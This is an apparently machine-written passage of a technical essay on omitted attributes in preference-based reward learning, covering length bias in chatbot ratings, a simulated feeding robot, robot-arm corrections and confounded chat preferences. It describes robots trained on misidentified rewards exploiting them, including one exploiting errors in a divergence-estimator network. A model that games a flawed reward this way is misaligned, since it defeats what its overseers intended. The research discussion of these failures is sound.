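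To run the test, a developer would need to record an instrument, such as the requested length, for every answer. Without an instrument, the residual would be an exact combination of length and the other represented attributes, and no amount of data could separate its weight from theirs. The test also needs many independent values of the instrument. Kim and Petrin derive the test's properties for a large number of markets, each of which can have few households. If the instrument is the average length of a language model's answers, each model counts as a market, and ten models would be too few however many comparisons the dataset contained. If the developer draws a new length limit for every answer, a few hundred prompts might be enough.

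Clinical advice would be a good place to try the test. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that raters often favoured longer answers even when they were no safer. The test could show whether raters were responding to some other attribute that comes with length, but not which one.

No published reward-learning study appears to have used a control function as of December 2026. Researchers usually try to remove the influence of length instead of estimating how much raters value it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find the neurons in a reward model that respond to length and other chosen attributes, then suppress their signals. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*,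 try to separate such influences from the hidden variables on which they train the reward model. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest, proposing randomly assigned response templates as an instrument, but does not test them on data. The templates are meant to set the format without affecting the content, but a template limited to three short bullet points may leave out a warning that a careful rater was looking for.

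## A feeding robot whose reward model cannot see the food

In the car and cable data, nobody could check a correction against the true effect of hidden quality. A simulation allows this check, because the experimenters write the raters' utility and can hide part of it from the learner. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022, revised 2023) uses such a simulation of a robot that feeds a person. The evidence is early and comes from simulated raters and small neural networks, but it shows the effect of omitting a single attribute unusually clearly.

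### Hiding the food

The task comes from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram et al., 2019), a physics simulator for robots that assist people with disabilities. A robot arm holds a spoon carrying small spheres that stand for food, and has 20 seconds (200 steps) to bring them to a person's mouth. The true reward rises as the spoon gets closer and as food enters the mouth. It falls if the robot spills food, pushes against the person or makes large movements.

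To create the comparisons, Tien and colleagues first trained an expert robot on the true reward. They then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, so the trajectories ranged from expert to random. In place of a human rater, a program marked the trajectory with the higher true reward as preferred. The largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairs of 324 trajectories. They trained a neural network on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trained the robot on the learned reward for a million steps.

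With full information, the learner's input included counts of the food particles in the mouth, on the floor and on the person. Tien and colleagues then hid the food from the learner:

| Reward used to train the robot | True reward earned | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, food visible | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned, food hidden | −120.8 | 4.0% |
| True reward, food hidden from the robot | 128.9 | 99.0% |

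The last row shows that the robot could sense enough to do the task. A robot can learn by trial and error which movements keep food on the spoon, as long as its reward falls when it spills food. The original simulator paper supports this. Erickson and colleagues gave their robots only information that a real robot could plausibly obtain, such as joint angles, forces and the position of the person's head. This information did not include the food, yet the best of four robots succeeded in 88% of trials with a person who kept still. The failure in the second row therefore comes from the learned reward.

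The 97.3% success rate is high even for a learner that can see the food. In another run with all the relevant information, the robot succeeded in only 60.3% of trials, which is still far above 4%. The better run seems to have used a larger network, since Tien and colleagues measured how far training moved the robot from the data and report the same value for that run as for a network with three layers of 256 units.

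### What the learner rewards instead

Tien and colleagues tested what the learner had picked up by slightly changing each input at every step of a trajectory and measuring how much the learned reward changed. With the food hidden, the learner put more weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth. It also gave weight to one joint angle and two components of the robot's action. They describe these three inputs as irrelevant to the true reward, although the true reward does penalise large actions overall. The robot steered the spoon close to the mouth without keeping the food on it.

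The way they made the data suggests why. Random actions shake food off the spoon and keep the spoon away from the mouth, so a spoon that got close usually still had food on it. The reward model therefore gives closeness some of the weight that belongs to food, just as it gave length some of the weight that belonged to accuracy in the hidden-accuracy world. The joint angle and the actions may have gained weight because they also indicate which trajectories the expert mostly controlled.

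But too much weight on closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the learner that saw the food had a similar bias. Its reward also depended on whether the person was fed, which kept the robot doing the task. As in the Suez example, even exactly the right weight would not be enough, because the robot would still have no reason to hold the spoon level. Comparing full spoons with empty ones at the mouth would not solve this either, since the two can look the same to the learner.

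Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. On the training data, the distance was 0.68 with the food hidden and 0.17 with it visible. Hiding the food therefore made the reward wrong even for ordinary trajectories, before the robot started to exploit it. A developer could not run this check in practice because it requires the true reward.

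### Accurate predictions, bad robots

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Tien and colleagues found that this accuracy says little about how the robot will behave. They report it for three tasks in which the learner had all the relevant information:

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
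| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward gave a score of 277 to the robot trained on it and only 124 to the robot trained on the true reward. Reinforcement learning had therefore found behaviour that the learned reward favoured, and was not the cause of the robot's poor performance. In a different set of runs, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse robots than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from fewer comparisons.

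Held-out comparisons contain the same kinds of trajectories as the training data, but optimisation leads the robot to new ones. In nearly all the feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learner could predict preferences by rewarding movement in one direction, without representing that the spoon should stop at the mouth. The trained robot carried on past the mouth and behind the person's head.

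None of these three failures involved a hidden attribute, and the study found several other causes that we should keep apart from the missing food:

- **Distractors.** In the reaching task, the speed of the arm's joints happened to be slightly correlated with reward, and the robot learned to spin its arm. Removing such irrelevant inputs helped a great deal. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the learner had misused the position of the spoon, which does matter.
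- **Noisy labels.** A simulated rater who chose at random in the way Bradley-Terry assumes mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Held-out accuracy stayed as high as with a perfect rater, but the robot did far worse.
- **Complex features.** The learner had all the measurements it needed to recognise a scratching motion, but the robot improved substantially only when Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated a successful scratch. The Suez date, too, was in the input but not in the features.

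*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) discusses the problem of spurious correlations and relates it to a known failure in a video game. The coin that players must collect was always on the right during training, so the trained agent could learn to run right instead of going for the coin. More varied levels would correct that mistake because the agent can see the coin, but more varied training data would not be enough for the feeding robot's reward model, which cannot see the food.

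Tien and colleagues also tried two general remedies. They collected new comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds, but its performance remained poor. When they penalised the robot for straying from the training data, its performance got worse. A separate network estimated how far the robot had strayed, and the robot seems to have exploited that network's errors as well.

### How optimisation enlarges the error

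An error that hardly affects predictions can dominate behaviour once training selects for high reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this by splitting the learned reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is the true acceptability of an output, between 0 and 1, and s is a spurious feature that earned rewards in the preference data. The share α measures how well the reward matches the truth. For the feeding robot, q would be how well it feeds the person and s would be closeness to the mouth, to the extent that the learner overvalues it.

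His example has three possible outputs and α = 0.6:

| Output | Reference probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, this reward looks good. Its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88. If we draw two different outputs from the reference model, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because the only mistakes involve output 3, which is rare.

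Training with a penalty λ multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. Output 3 loses 0.30 to output 1 on the true part of the reward but gains 0.32 on the spurious part, so it leads by 0.02. Its odds against output 1 therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.02/λ), which is only 1.2 when λ is 0.1 but 55 when λ is 0.005. Gans compares the reference model with the limit in which the penalty vanishes, and the same formula gives the steps between:

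| Penalty λ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Moderate training helps, because it mostly replaces output 2 with output 1. Once output 2 is gone, further training can raise the reward only by replacing output 1 with output 3. When λ is below about 0.008, the result is worse than no training. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

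The standard training of the feeding robot had no such penalty, which puts it at the bottom of the table. Gans recommends a larger λ when the reward may be wrong. The failed penalty in the robot experiment isn't strong evidence against this advice, because his formula assumes that the developer can calculate the divergence exactly. This is much easier for a chatbot, whose reference model assigns a probability to every answer, than for a robot, where another network has to estimate the divergence. Even the best λ only limits the damage, because it adds no information about the food.

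### Replacing the food by its expected value

A learner that knows how food behaves on a spoon can do better, because the robot's movements and sensor readings contain clues about the food. Suppose food stays on the spoon with probability 0.6 after a sharp tilt. A force sensor then gives a light reading, which it does 80% of the time when the spoon is empty and 10% of the time when it is full. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the food is still there is

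0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16

The learner can use this number in place of the missing attribute. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse such a method in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, published in June. It has three steps:

1. Estimate a model of how the hidden state changes and how it affects what the sensors record.
2. Go through each recorded trajectory and update the probability of every hidden state, as in the spoon example. These probabilities are the learner's belief.
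3. Replace each hidden feature with its average under the belief, add up the features over the trajectory, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the differences between trajectories.

*RLAF* (2025) proposes a more flexible variant, in which the belief itself is an input to the reward model.

If the beliefs are right, the substitution leaves out only the difference between the food on the spoon and its expected value given everything the robot recorded. This difference averages zero for every possible record, so it is uncorrelated with every attribute that the learner computes from the record. Omitting it therefore shrinks the weights but doesn't reverse their signs. The shrinking may be uneven, because the fate of the food is less certain after a jerky movement than after a smooth one. Zolnouri and Cayci use only the observations up to each moment, so some correlation with later sensor readings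 could remain.

Unlike the constants for individual cars, beliefs are also available for trajectories that no rater has judged. So the reward falls when the robot tilts the spoon, even if nobody has compared that movement, as long as the model of the food still holds.

#### What the bounds guarantee

Zolnouri and Cayci prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the error in the estimated weights is at most

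C₁√(d/N) + C₂√ε

where d is the number of weights, N is the number of comparisons and ε is a bound on the average error in the beliefs. More comparisons reduce only the first term. To halve the second, the developer has to cut the belief error to a quarter, which takes a better model of the world and not more raters.

The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that they choose by expected reward under the correct belief, as if they had to infer the hidden state from the same record as the robot. Raters who watch the food fall know more, so the bound does not cover them. The argument about the remainder suggests that the method would still help, but its weights would be closer to zero.

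Two further conditions make the guarantee almost useless for feeding. The first is that errors in the belief must fade. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states under the same action, and let κ_Φ be the same for sensor readings. The proof requires

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Spilled food does not return to the spoon. If a careful movement has a 1% chance per step of spilling it, κ_P is at most 0.01 and κ_Φ must exceed 0.996, so the sensors would have to give almost the same readings whether the spoon was full or empty. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic systems, so the method might work well even where the proof does not apply.

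The second problem is the length of the task, because C₁ grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the paper's 10-step test, C₁ contains a factor of about 10. With features and weights of the same size, this factor would exceed 10¹⁷ in a 200-step feeding trial.

That test used 20 hidden states, five reward weights and up to 50,000 simulated comparisons. The error fell with more comparisons and was generally larger when the beliefs were worse, as the theory predicts. However, Zolnouri and Cayci added errors directly to the beliefs instead of inferring the beliefs from sensor data, and they didn't train a policy on the result.

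A feeding robot would also need a source for its model of the food. If its records contain only joint angles and positions, the developer cannot use them to work out how often food falls off the spoon, no matter how many there are. The developer could learn this from a physics simulator or from a few trials with a camera on the spoon. If the camera recorded every trial, the food would no longer be an omitted attribute.

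## A robot arm corrected for reasons it does not model

The developers of a feeding robot know that spilled food matters, even if their learner cannot represent it. But people also correct robots for reasons that no developer anticipated. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to detect such corrections, so that a robot would at least not draw the wrong conclusion from them. In later work, the robot also asks people for what its model is missing.

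In the experiments, a seven-joint robot arm carries a cup to a table while a person stands nearby. The person can push the arm at any time, and the robot then adjusts its reward and replans the rest of its path. The reward is a weighted sum of attributes the robot represents, such as the cup's distance from the table, added up along the path.

### How a push changes the wrong weight

Let x_R be the totals of the represented attributes along the planned path and x_H the totals along the path after the push. The standard update is

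new β = old β + α(x_H − x_R)

where α is the size of the learning step. If the person presses the arm down, the total distance from the table falls, so the weight on that distance falls too, and the robot stays lower for the rest of the task.

Now suppose she pushes the arm away from her body, and the robot has no feature for that distance. Her push will probably also change the cup's height a little. The update treats this change as intended, so the robot moves closer to the table, which she never wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person tries to keep the cup upright, but the robot represents only distance from the table. The robot learns a false weight on that distance, and its path starts to oscillate.

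Keeping a probability distribution over the weights, as Bayesian methods do, would not solve this, because here every set of weights leaves out the attribute the person cares about.

### Estimating confidence from wasted effort

The remedy assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push down. If she pushes mostly sideways, she probably wants something else.

In the model, the probability of a push u is proportional to exp(c · (value of the resulting path − effort)), where effort is the squared size of the push, ‖u‖². The parameter c is usually called rationality. A person with c = 0 pushes at random, and one with a very large c almost always chooses the best push. Most methods fix c in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it for each push and use it as a measure of how well the represented attributes explain what the person did:

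1. Calculate how the push changes the represented attributes.
2. Find u*, the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. Find the c that makes the actual push most likely. The likelihood is proportional to c^(k/2) · exp(−c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of joints. It peaks at

c = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The more effort the person seems to have wasted, the lower the confidence.

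The robot also needs to know how low is too low. To find out, the researchers asked 12 people to push the arm once to change its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. They then ran the estimator on the recordings several times, each time giving the robot a different set of features. Confidence was close to zero when the robot lacked the attribute that the person was correcting, and significantly higher when it had it (p = 0.0017). These recordings give q, the probability that a push with a given c concerns a represented attribute. The new update is

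new β = old β + α · p · (x_H − x_R)

where

p = q · exp(new β · (x_H − x_R)) / (q · exp(new β · (x_H − x_R)) + (1 − q) · n)

Here n is the probability density of the observed change in x if that change was only a side effect. The new β appears on both sides, so the computer has to solve the equation numerically. When p is 1, the equation is the standard update, and when p is 0, the robot ignores the push.

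Suppose the arm can move only down and sideways, so k is 2. Distance from the table is the only represented attribute, its weight is zero, and α is 1. A person pushes the arm away from her body with a force of 10 and accidentally presses it down with a force of 2, which lowers the total distance from the table by 0.2. Her effort is 10² + 2² = 104. A push of 2 straight down would have changed the distance by the same amount with an effort of 4, so she wasted an effort of 100, and c is 2/(2 × 100) = 0.01. If q is 0.1 at this level of confidence and n is 0.9, then p is about 0.11, and the weight moves to −0.02, compared with −0.2 under the standard update. If she had instead pushed down with a force of 10 and sideways with a force of 2, she would have wasted an effort of only 4, and c would have been 0.25.

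In a user study, 12 people who had never used the robot corrected it in four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's reward model included the relevant attribute in one task but not in the other. Each participant did all four tasks with both the standard learner and the new one, and saw the desired path beforehand.

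The main measure was regret, the difference in attributes between the robot's path and the desired one. When the robot's model lacked the attribute, regret was significantly lower with the new method (p = 0.001), and the weights also moved less (p = 0.0025). When the model had the attribute, neither measure differed significantly, so the caution did no detectable harm. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push does not teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

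### When the laptop stands in for the body

The 2020 paper applies the same idea to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a cupboard shelf to the table, past a laptop. The robot represented three attributes: the speed of the movement, the distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine levels of confidence from 0.01 to 100, and calculated the probability of each pairing. The researchers gave four instructions:

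| Instruction | Represented? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights for 10 of 12 people | Right weights, fairly high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence, no weights favoured | Even lower confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | For some paths, high confidence that the laptop matters; for others, low confidence | Low confidence, laptop slightly favoured |
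| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Right weights, fairly high confidence |

The last row is a false alarm. The best path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked like mistakes. Low confidence can therefore mean that the model of human behaviour is wrong, even if no attribute is missing. Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish this cause from a missing attribute.

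The third row shows a more serious failure. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. A preference for protecting the laptop explained these paths very well, so the robot was highly confident in the wrong explanation. The researchers describe this kind of error, in which a robot lacks the right attribute but can still explain what people do, as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. Adding more features might not help, because a more flexible learner is more likely to find a wrong explanation that fits.

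The length example shows why this happens. Multiplying all the weights by a number has the same effect on choices as multiplying c by that number, so the researchers fix the overall size of the weights at 1. Confidence is then the size of the weights relative to the noise, which attenuation shrinks. With only one weight, as in the length example, confidence is the absolute value of the estimate. If accuracy is unrelated to length, confidence is 0.22. As the correlation rises to 0.25, confidence falls to zero, because the omitted accuracy cancels the raters' dislike of length. But at a correlation of 0.8 the estimate is 0.70, so confidence is about three times as high as it was with no correlation, and the estimate has the wrong sign. A rule that ignored data with low confidence would therefore ignore the harmless estimate of zero and accept the estimate of 0.70, which is the worst of the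 three.

A model with the wrong weight can predict choices perfectly, as in the two worlds with the same comparisons, so economists would not expect a measure of fit to detect endogeneity. Kim and Petrin's test therefore relies on an instrument. It can detect an omitted attribute that is correlated with the represented ones even when confidence stays high, but it would miss an unrelated one, which low confidence can reveal.

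Bobu and colleagues recommend collecting more data and more varied data. Here only the variety would help, and only if a path's distances from the person and the laptop vary independently. Their pooled result was tentative because some people happened to take a short path close to the laptop. If all 12 had stayed clear of it, pooling would have increased the robot's confidence in the wrong answer. A developer could avoid relying on luck by moving the laptop between demonstrations. This would change each path's distance from the laptop but not from the person, so the laptop's position could serve as an instrument. People who cared only about their own body would ignore the move, which would be evidence that the laptop does not matter.

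In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a co-author of both papers, recommends that learners keep a full distribution over possible rewards. She argues that this handles spurious correlations but not systematically biased feedback. For the robot arm, it would work only if some of the possible rewards included distance from the body. Otherwise the distribution would concentrate on rewards that involve the laptop.

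### Teaching the robot a new attribute

Ignoring a correction avoids some harm but leaves the person's wish unmet. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed that the robot instead ask for data specifically about the missing attribute. They developed the method further in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022).

When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person holds the arm directly above the laptop and then moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The attribute should decrease all the way along the trace, so any two points on it form a comparison. A trace with 31 points, the average in one set of experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A neural network φ learns the attribute from these pairs by the Bradley-Terry formula:

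P(s has more of the attribute than s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

A second term in the loss moves φ towards one value at all starting points and another at all end points. The robot then adds φ to its features with a weight that starts at zero, and uses the original push to update that weight.

An expert could teach simple attributes, such as distance from the table, with only four traces. Twelve less experienced users each gave ten traces for each of three attributes by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The attributes learned from their traces had errors much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. When the robot lacked only one attribute, adding a user-taught version gave a more accurate reward than a neural network that learned from an expert's demonstrations on a real arm. But when the robot started with no attributes and users taught it every one, the advantage disappeared,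 perhaps because it is hard to show distances in three dimensions with a mouse.

These users all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which attributes to teach. It is less clear whether people could identify the attribute behind their own corrections. Bobu and colleagues cite comfort as an example of something a person may want but not know how to demonstrate.

The inputs must also contain the information needed to calculate the attribute. In these experiments, the network received the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it, from which it could calculate the distance to a laptop. No trace could teach the feeding robot about food that its inputs do not record. Even when the inputs contain the necessary information, the traces can also contain misleading correlations. These made it hard for the network to learn from positions and angles together, so the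 researchers gave it only one or the other.

### A missing attribute or a misplaced one

Low confidence can also arise when the robot already has the right attribute but learned it in a different setting. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop in the middle of the table, and someone then moves the laptop. The learned feature may still penalise the old position. If a person pushes the arm away from the new position, she will seem to be responding to an attribute the robot lacks, and the robot will ask her to teach one it already has. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that features added this way would accumulate and create new spurious correlations.

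Their solution is to test whether an old feature would explain the push if it had moved with the object:

1. Measure how far the object has moved since training.
2. Shift the original path and the corrected path back by that distance, as if the object were still in its old place.
3. Calculate the confidence for each feature on the shifted paths.
4. If a feature now explains the push, attach it to the object's new position. If none does, ask the person to teach a new one.

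In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, a person pushed the arm away from the laptop's new position. The laptop and vase features were both zero on the original and corrected paths, so neither could explain the push. On the shifted paths, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6 and the vase feature stayed at zero. The robot therefore linked the laptop feature to the laptop and moved that feature to the laptop's new position.

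Lourenço and colleagues report no success rates, so this example illustrates the method rather than measuring how well it works. They also assume that each correction concerns only one feature. If the robot doesn't know which object a new one corresponds to, it has to try several shifts. Still, the example shows how a change in the environment can separate attributes that were inseparable in training. If a vase always stood on the laptop, the robot could not tell which one people wanted it to avoid, but it could find out once someone moved either of them.

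### Asking about a named attribute

A robot can have a feature for an attribute and still be unable to learn its weight because the attribute has too little effect on people's demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at varying distances even though she cares about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, May 2026) models this by multiplying each weight β_i by an attention level a_i. The robot can infer only the product from demonstrations, so it cannot distinguish an a_i near zero from a β_i near zero. Similarly, when people compare two chatbot answers, a difference they don't notice looks like a small one.

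The robot identifies attributes that people probably neglected by looking for ones that vary widely across demonstrations. It compares each attribute's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator pursues that attribute and where the demonstrator ignores it. Then it tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When fitting the weights, the learner assumes that the person paid high attention to the named attribute and low attention to the others in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random attributes.

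In another study, 12 people guided a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they received no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current plan or heard which attribute it was uncertain about. The true reward, measured as a fraction of the range between the worst and best test paths, changed by −0.018 with no guidance, −0.016 after watching the robot and +0.021 after the explanation. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain was only about 2% of the range.

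Most of this gain came from the assumption about attention. Without that assumption, the demonstrations that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When the learner made the assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation can still be useful, because the learner can reasonably assume that people attended to the laptop only if it asked them to. People who had watched the robot's plan often misidentified the attribute it was missing. But the study gives little evidence that the explanations made the demonstrations themselves more informative.

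Part of the problem was that people interpreted the phrase "distance to the laptop" differently. Some kept a safe working distance, while others moved as far away as possible. Distances varied more across participants after the explanation (standard deviation 0.137) than with no guidance (0.062). Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

The study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in a home. The robot always named the right attribute, and the researchers told participants in advance to care about all four objectives. The method needs a list of candidate attributes, which a developer can write or have a language model generate. The robot cannot ask about anything not on the list.

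In the body and laptop case, neither low confidence nor high variance would prompt the robot to ask a question, because it can explain the paths and they all stay clear of the laptop. It would have to ask about a conclusion it was already confident in, such as whether the laptop matters to the person. A person who cared only about her own body could then say no. Merker and colleagues propose asking whether an attribute matters before collecting demonstrations, but only for attributes the robot is uncertain about. Showing the person the planned path might not reveal the mistake, because when the laptop is in its usual place, a robot that avoids the laptop can move just like one that avoids her body.

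## Chat preferences, unrecorded purposes and edited responses

A robot can ask the person next to it whether the laptop matters, but a chatbot developer often has only a log of prompts, responses and choices. In many chat datasets, the same person wrote the prompt and chose the response, and her reason for asking influenced both. For example, a doctor may ask about a rare drug interaction and prefer the response full of technical terms. If the log doesn't record that she is a doctor, the learner may infer that everyone who asks about rare interactions prefers technical language.

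The omitted attribute here belongs to the rater, not the response. It still causes endogeneity because it is correlated with the kind of prompt, which the learner does represent.

### When the same person asks and judges

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this effect in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with a chatbot. In one part of the dataset, people asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other part, they tried to provoke harmful responses, and the less harmful response counts as the preferred one. The original data therefore can't show which response a person concerned with harm would have picked when the request was for help. Siththaranjan and colleagues had filled this gap with synthetic labels, so that every pair of responses had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

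These labels allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to vary ρ, which in their study is the share of training examples where the rater's purpose matches the kind of prompt. In the original data, ρ is 1.0. At 0.5, purpose and prompt are unrelated, as if the developer had handed out prompts at random. They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons at each of six values of ρ. All three received the purpose along with an embedding of the text:

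- The base model treats the purpose as one more input to a single network.
- The multihead model computes one set of features from the text, then uses a separate output network for each purpose.
- The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the purpose from those features. Training pushes the features to make this guess fail, so that they carry less information about the kind of prompt.

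The table gives the accuracy on new examples. In mismatched cases, someone concerned with harm judges a request for help, or the reverse.

| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |

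With the original data, all three models do little better than chance on mismatched cases, and the more elaborate designs don't help. When 10% of the data is mismatched, the adversarial model gains 5.4 points, more than half its gain from full randomisation. Its accuracy on matched cases is slightly higher at 1.0 than at 0.5, so a developer who tested only on matched cases would see no reason to randomise.

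The learners in this study knew each rater's purpose, which chat logs rarely record. Without it, assigning prompts at random would still break the link between purpose and prompt, but the learner could only estimate an average over people with different purposes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their picks. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on picks with stated reasons. On data that differed from its training data, the model was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the methods they compared it with.

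Assigning prompts to raters at random can also exclude the raters who perceive the omitted attribute. Someone who asks whether the pharmacy on the corner is open knows which corner she means and when she is asking, but a stranger who judges the responses a week later knows neither. A developer could instead let the author of each prompt judge the responses and randomise which ones she sees, but the results would then apply only to people who write that kind of prompt.

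### Options chosen to suit the chooser

Online shops create a similar problem when they show customers products they will probably like, because the options in the data then depend on the tastes a researcher wants to estimate. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, illustrate this with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Adding a fish to the options changes nobody's preferences, but cat people see a fish 25% of the time and dog people 75%.

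When the options are a cat and a dog, half of the people choosing are cat people, and 50% of choices are dogs. When a fish is also an option, nine in ten are dog people, and 70% of choices are dogs. If everyone saw the same options, 62.5% of choices would be dogs with or without the fish. The fish seems to make dogs more attractive because more of the people who see it are dog people.

Inverse probability weighting corrects this by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to see the options they saw:

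1. A cat person has a 3/4 chance of seeing only the cat and the dog, so her choice from that pair gets a weight of 4/3. A dog person has a 1/4 chance, so his choice gets a weight of 4.
2. Cat people who saw this pair make up 3/16 of all choosers, and so do dog people who saw it. After weighting, these shares become 1/4 and 3/4, which are the shares in the population.
3. The weighted share of dogs is 1/4 × 25% + 3/4 × 75%, or 62.5%.

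Weighting requires that everyone had some chance of seeing each set of options, and that the choosers' recorded traits account for any link between a person and the options she saw. The second condition is plausible if a recommender selected the options using traits that the company recorded, but much less so if people found the options by browsing, because their tastes guided the search.

The alternative is a regression control, which adds the recorded traits to the utility formula. In the pet example, this would mean estimating separate preferences for cat people and dog people. The method can recover the preferences of each kind of person as well as the average, but only if the traits capture everything about people that affects their choices and the utility formula is correct.

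#### Commuters and hotel guests

Tomlinson and colleagues applied regression controls to surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. Among commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among those who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. Earlier researchers had taken such patterns as evidence that extra options change the appeal of the others. But the options in these surveys depended on the traveller. For example, walking counted as an option only for trips under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household.

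A model in which options affect each other's appeal fitted the commuting data much better than one without such effects, raising the log-likelihood by 85. After Tomlinson and colleagues controlled for travellers' traits, the gain fell to 20 and was no longer significant (p = 0.08). For shopping trips, the gain fell from 96 to 29 (p = 0.36). Differences between travellers therefore probably explain most of the apparent effect.

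The analysis of Expedia hotel bookings used weighting, because details such as the number of children in a party are more likely to explain the search results than to describe a guest's tastes fully. Weighting greatly reduced the apparent dislike of high prices. If Expedia shows people hotels that already suit them, they can book the cheapest, which makes price seem more important to them than it is. In the car data, hidden quality had the opposite effect and made buyers seem more tolerant of high prices than they were.

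The weighted model also fitted much better, with a log-likelihood of −786,653 instead of −839,499 in the simplest version. Tomlinson and colleagues take this as a sign that the choices are more consistent with utility maximisation once the confounding is removed. But the weighted log-likelihood is an estimate of how well the model would predict choices from random sets of hotels. Random sets contain more obviously unsuitable hotels, so choices from them should be easier to predict anyway. The data included no bookings from random sets to check the result against.

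#### Weighting chat preferences

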